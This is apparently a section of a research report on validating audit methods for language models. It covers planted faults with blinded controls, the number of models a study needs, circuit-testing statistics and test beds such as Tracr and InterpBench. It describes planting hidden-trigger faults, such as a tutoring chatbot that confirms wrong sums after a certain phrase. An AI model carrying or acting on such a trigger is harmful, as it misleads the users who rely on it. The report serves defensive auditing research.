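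## What validation would an auditor need?

Most of the steps in a study that could validate an audit method already appear in published work, though usually in separate papers. The table lists the steps in order and marks those inferred from problems in earlier studies.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State whether the method should detect a fault, locate it, guide a repair or clear a model | Inference: each claim needs different evidence |
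| 2. Plant several kinds of fault, and give healthy controls the same amount of harmless training | The clinical-network study had planted faults and controls; matching the training is an inference |
| 3. Hide from the auditors which models are faulty | Published blind audits |
| 4. Write the scoring rules before the audits begin | The clinical-network study |
| 5. Try cheap alternatives on the same models | Published proposals and comparisons |
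| 6. Vary seeds, data and model families together, and hold out whole groups | Partly published; holding out whole fault types and families is an inference |
| 7. Use enough independent models | Inference from standard statistics |
| 8. Test any claimed mechanism and report how stable it is | Published proposals |

### Decide what the method is for

To support a claim of detection, researchers need both faulty and healthy models. For localisation, they must know where the fault is, or at least show that the named component beats random choices of similar size. For repair, they must make the same change elsewhere and check that the chosen place gives a better or longer-lasting result. Clearance is the hardest claim to support, because a single missed fault can make it wrong.

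The standard of success also has to match the claim. Suppose a method identifies the right layer in 3 of 10 models with 24 layers each. Random guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time, so the method is clearly better than chance. But an auditor who relied on it would blame the wrong layer 70% of the time.

### Faults, controls and blinding

For the tutoring chatbot, researchers could train some copies to agree with any wrong sum and others to agree only when the child uses a particular phrase. Further copies could learn a wrong rule for rounding, or make mistakes with fractions only in word problems. Each healthy control should start from the same original model and get the same amount of harmless training, so that a method can't score well just by detecting retraining.

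Somebody other than the auditors should plant the faults, give the models random names and keep the key. The auditors shouldn't know how many models are faulty. If the auditor is a language model, the researchers should also run it without access to the audited models' weights, as in the clinical-network study.

The scoring rules should specify in advance what counts as a correct answer, how many guesses an auditor gets and how to score a case where she reaches no verdict. AuditBench allowed ten guesses, which is reasonable for generating leads but far too many for a verdict. If the auditor reaches no verdict on a healthy model, that model should count as not cleared.

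Deciding what counts as the correct location is harder, because a fault may have many valid repairs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, studied mistakes in how developers set up small networks, such as a wrong learning rate or loss function. Starting from each faulty network, they changed one setting at a time, trained each version ten times and looked for versions that did at least as well as the known repair. They found an average of 69 alternative repairs for each planted fault and 28 for each real one.

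They then counted these alternatives as correct too. This raised the average recall (the share of true faults found) of DeepFD, a tool that identifies faults from a network's behaviour in training, from 0.31 to 0.61. Accepting only one answer can therefore underrate a method. But accepting more answers also raises the score of random guessing. If any of 5 layers out of 24 counts as correct, a random choice is right 21% of the time, so researchers should score random choices against the same list.

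### Cheap alternatives

Sharkey and colleagues' highest standard for interpretability methods is a fair comparison with relevant alternatives on real tasks that were not hand-picked. They note that such comparisons are still uncommon and that current methods have not proved consistently useful in them.

Kim and colleagues' results show why this step matters. They compared repair tools with a random search through the settings, and measured each tool's improvement as a share of the known repair's improvement. With time for about 20 training runs, the median was 0.55 for random search, 0.55 for HEBO, an optimiser that won a competition in 2020, and 0.18 for AutoTrainer, a tool built to repair networks.

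GPT-4 did far better, with a median of 1.0, but it apparently didn't need a diagnosis. In a preliminary test, telling GPT which settings were faulty made little difference to its repairs. In the main test, its repairs of a news classifier averaged 81% accuracy for each of the seven planted faults. The most likely explanation is that it suggested much the same sensible settings each time.

For a language model, the simpler alternatives should include prompting it in varied ways, computing basic statistics of the weights, and ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. Each should get the same time, computing power and care in tuning as the method under test.

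Researchers should run the competing methods on the same models, because only models on which two methods disagree help determine which is better. Suppose a gradient method finds six faults that chatting with the model misses, and chatting finds none that the gradient method misses. If the methods were equally good, all six disagreements would favour the same method about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). With only five disagreements, this would happen about 6% of the time, which is weak grounds for preferring the method that needs more resources.

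### Why seeds are not independent faults

A validation study has to vary the fault type, training data, architecture and seed independently. If every faulty model were a Llama and every healthy one a Qwen, a method could get a perfect score by recognising the model family. In a crossed design, researchers train models with several seeds for every combination of fault type, dataset and model family.

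Extra seeds add less evidence than they seem to, because copies made by the same recipe tend to be easy or hard to audit together. If researchers train m copies in each group, and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, then N models carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose researchers test a method on 15 faulty models in five groups of three, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.8. If the method finds half of all the faults, this correlation means that after finding one, it will find the fault in another copy from the same group 90% of the time. The 15 models provide as much information as 15/(1 + 2 × 0.8), or 5.8, independent ones. Training ten copies in each group would raise the total to 50 models, but they would provide only as much information as 6.1 independent ones. The researchers would learn much more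 by planting new kinds of fault.

Seeds are still worth having. Without them, nobody could tell whether a method failed on a kind of fault or on one unlucky copy.

The same problem arises when researchers divide models between developing a method and testing it. A random split will put copies from one recipe in both sets, so the method will be tested on faults nearly the same as those used to develop it. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, avoided this by keeping related cases together. They compared 46 versions of their method on 25 cases, then tested the best on 16 others, averaging the results over five seeds.

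An auditor needs a stricter division, in which researchers should hold out at least one whole fault type, such as hidden triggers, and one whole model family until the method is final. This still tests the method on only one new fault type and one new family. Researchers can get more evidence by developing the method several times, leaving out a different fault type each time.

### How many models?

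If a method raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy models, the chance that it raises none on n independent healthy models is 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 models and 4.8% for 59. Researchers who test 59 healthy models and see no false alarm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. The other numbers in the table are calculated the same way.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Independent models needed, if the method makes no mistakes |
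|---|---|
| False-alarm rate below 10% | 29 healthy |
| False-alarm rate below 5% | 59 healthy |
| False-alarm rate below 1% | 299 healthy |
| Sensitivity above 90% | 29 faulty |
| Sensitivity above 95% | 59 faulty |

Small studies provide only weak evidence of a method's accuracy. If a method reports no fault in two healthy controls, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%. If it finds all three examples of a fault, its sensitivity could still be as low as 37%.

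The 59-model test is also hard for a good method to pass. A method with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have a 45% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 59 models. Researchers can allow some false alarms if they set the number beforehand and test more models: 93 to allow one, 124 to allow two and 181 to allow four. The same method would pass the 181-model test 96% of the time.

All these figures assume independent models. If the healthy controls came in groups of three with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, researchers would need about 154 of them to match 59 independent ones.

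A crossed study of four fault types, two datasets, three model families and three seeds would have 72 faulty models. At the same correlation, they would give about as much information as 28 independent ones, so a perfect score would show a sensitivity of at least about 90% for this mixture of faults. But each fault type would have only 18 models, equivalent to about 7 independent ones, so a perfect score would show only that sensitivity to that fault type was above 65%. Groups that share a model family or a fault type may also give similar results, which would lower both bounds.

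### Test beds with known mechanisms

Researchers who plant a fault in a model by training know that it is faulty but not which component is responsible. To check a localisation directly, they need a network whose workings they already know.

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that makes such networks. A researcher writes a short program, for example to reverse a sequence or calculate the share of its letters that are x, and Tracr converts it into the weights of a transformer. The paper compares ordinary interpretability research to designing a microscope lens without ever being able to look at a familiar object. It also concedes that researchers will probably never compile a complete language model this way.

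Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no component represents several features at once. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the original program from the compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote behaved the same as the originals. This suggests that compiled mechanisms are unusually easy to read.

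Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made the networks more realistic. They began with a program or a known circuit, decided which components of a new transformer should carry out each step, and trained the transformer with three penalties:

1. Run the network normally, and penalise wrong answers.
2. Replace the activation of a component in the circuit with its value from another input, and make the matching change in the original program. Penalise any difference between the two outputs.
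3. Replace the activation of a component outside the circuit, and penalise any change in the answer.

An earlier method used only the first two penalties. With those alone, a network meant to calculate 3x + 2 with one component could pass every test even though other components also affected its answer.

The collection now has 86 small transformers, nearly all based on compiled programs. Their weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network, and the models also respond more like one when researchers remove components. Gupta and colleagues compared five ways of finding circuits on 16 of them. ACDC, which patches connections and discards those with little effect, clearly beat a method that learns which whole components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

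Tan and colleagues added eight of 30 candidate networks, discarding those that failed a check, and trained a program to recognise circuits across many cases. In the median unseen case, the program scored a connection inside the circuit higher than one outside it about 95% of the time. A version that ignored how the connections meet did so about 93% of the time, so most of the success came from information about individual connections.

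These results don't show that the methods would work as well in a large model. Each InterpBench network performs a single task, so it has too few features for them to overlap, and overlapping features are one of the main difficulties in language models. Training also stops the network's other components from affecting the task, but only on the kinds of input used in training.

The networks contain known skills rather than known faults, but researchers could adapt them by training one network on a correct program and another on the same program with one wrong step. This would give them a fault with a known location and a closely matched control without the fault.

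### Are planted faults easier to find?

A validation study would suffer from spectrum bias if planted faults were easier to find than natural ones. The most direct evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested five tools on 13 planted faults and 9 real cases that developers posted on Stack Overflow. The table gives average recall, first counting only the original repair as correct, then also accepting alternatives.

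| Tool | Planted → real, one right answer | Planted → real, alternatives allowed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 → 0.04 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
| Neuralint | 0.31 → 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.22 |
| UMLAUT | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0.35 → 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.79 |

Every tool did worse on real faults than on planted ones, and three found hardly any of the real faults. GPT-4's perfect score on planted faults would have been a very misleading guide to its performance on real ones.

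Part of the gap may come from the number of faults, since each planted case had one and the real cases averaged 2.7. Only two real cases had a single fault, and GPT-4's recall was 1.0 in one and 0.1 in the other, so there is too little data to tell. The researchers had excluded planted faults that did very little or very great damage, so the planted faults were not simply more severe than the real ones.

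These were mistakes in the training settings of small networks, so they are only indirect evidence about faults in a language model's weights. However, the repair experiments by Bolla and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their edits removed damage the researchers had put directly into the weights but barely helped with faults that came from training.

A validation study should therefore include some natural faults, even if there are few. Developers could supply old model versions containing faults that users later reported, along with the versions that fixed them. The researchers should report sensitivity separately for planted and natural faults.

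### Testing a proposed circuit

If an auditor claims to have found the circuit behind a fault, she can test the claim without knowing the true circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed five statistical tests, three of which describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the whole model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
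- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should have no relation to the whole model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Two came from compiled Tracr programs. The other four each perform one task: continuing a repeated pattern, filling in a variable name in a Python program's documentation, identifying an indirect object, or choosing a later year.

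| Test | Two compiled circuits | Repeated pattern | Python documentation | Indirect object | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test were the only ones from GPT-2 small, and the rest came from much smaller models. About half of the connections in the later-year circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

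The other two tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, it must beat at least 96 of them, which is enough to show at the usual 5% level that it beats at least 90% of all such circuits. On faithfulness, the two GPT-2 circuits did this even against random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so they are far from arbitrary, even though they failed the ideal tests.

The last test measures the damage from removing each circuit. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. But in the two GPT-2 tasks, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing everything, at least when the replacement values came from partner prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that this kind of damage is not enough to judge a circuit.

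An auditor should be careful with the equivalence and independence tests, because a circuit passes them if the data don't show a problem. A circuit that beat the model on 20 of 100 prompts would fail the equivalence test, but one that beat it at the same rate on only 10 prompts would pass. An auditor could therefore make a circuit more likely to pass by collecting less data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these tests miss a bad circuit.

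A safer rule would require a 95% confidence interval that lies wholly between 40% and 60%. If the circuit outscored the model on exactly half of the prompts, about 100 prompts would be enough. The auditor should also report the size of the differences, since a circuit that always scored 0.001 below the model would fail the equivalence test even though the difference is too small to matter in practice.

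### What to report about stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much a circuit's error rate varies and how much bootstrap circuits overlap. They also ask researchers to justify their settings and to say so if a mechanism appears only under one combination of settings.

Their third recommendation is to vary the strength of the intervention. When they added noise to GPT-2 small's input, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. An auditor who tried only that level could get an unusually unstable result, while one who tried only a much higher or lower level might miss the instability.

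Wu and colleagues distinguish variation between samples, between phrasings and between individual prompts, so a single stability score isn't enough. The auditor should report each kind of variation separately, and narrow her claim if the components change with the phrasing.

### Must a method find the true mechanism?

Some of these tests measure whether a method is useful, and others measure whether it has found the mechanism the model uses. A method could pass one kind of test and fail the other, so researchers have to decide which matters more.

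One argument for judging a method by its usefulness is that people audit models to find and fix faults. If a gradient method finds more faults than chatting with the model does, with no more false alarms, an auditor has good reason to use it even if nobody can explain why it works. Requiring a method to identify the true mechanism may also be unrealistic, since Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

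The argument for requiring evidence about mechanism is that a validation study shows usefulness only on the faults it tests. A method that detects traces left by planting a fault, rather than the fault itself, could beat every alternative in the study and then fail on a natural fault. Knowing the mechanism can also show what a repair might damage. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a study of GPT-2 Medium in which the circuits for identifying an indirect object and for naming an object's colour shared about 78% of their most important attention heads. An engineer who altered those heads to fix one skill would need to retest the other.

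Sharkey and colleagues describe tests that fall between these positions. Researchers should be able to use a good explanation to predict what happens when they switch off a component, and to design an unusual prompt that makes the model fail. These tests don't require a unique circuit. For example, if the auditor thinks layer 15 responds to the words "is that right?", she can predict that the chatbot will also agree with wrong dates after those words, and that it will stop agreeing with wrong sums without them. Cases she chose after seeing the results would be much weaker evidence.

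An auditor can judge detection and repair by whether they are useful, provided that the test includes new kinds of fault. Usefulness is not enough to support a claim such as "layer 15 made the model confirm wrong sums", which needs successful predictions and evidence that other layers don't explain the fault equally well. Neither standard is enough to clear a model, because it may have faults that nobody thought to plant in the tests.

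### Cost and access

A study on small networks is feasible. Gupta and colleagues usually needed one to eight hours on a single graphics processor to train each network, so training 59 healthy controls would take 59 to 472 hours.

Nobody could repeat the initial training of a frontier model dozens of times for a validation study. Researchers would have to fine-tune copies of one trained model, which would let them vary the fault and the fine-tuning seed but not the original seed or the architecture. The full crossed design is therefore realistic only for smaller models, and a frontier study would mainly check whether the results from smaller models also hold for larger ones.

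Even that would be expensive. A study with 72 faulty copies and 59 healthy ones would require training, storing and auditing 131 models. With a trillion weights each, at two bytes per weight, the copies would take up 262 terabytes. Training small added matrices for each copy would sharply reduce the storage needed, but it would also limit the form of the planted faults and might make them easier to recognise. It would be sensible to test a method on small networks first, then on large open models, and to pay for a frontier study only if the method had beaten the cheaper alternatives in both.

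Anyone can compute gradients for an open model. Ordinary chat services don't provide gradients, so an auditor of a closed model needs the developer's permission or a law that compels access. Even if the Illinois Act's access clause covers weights, it doesn't mention making faulty copies of the model for a validation study.

A developer could protect its weights by running the auditor's code on its own computers and returning only the scores. But the developer would still control which models were faulty and which results the auditor saw. To keep the study blind, an independent group would have to choose the faults, keep the record of which copies had them, and confirm that the developer had run the code on the right copies. Outside evaluators working inside the laboratory, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, would be well placed to do this. They would also need to make sure that the developer deleted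 the faulty copies afterwards, because a frontier model with a planted fault could cause harm if it were used outside the study.
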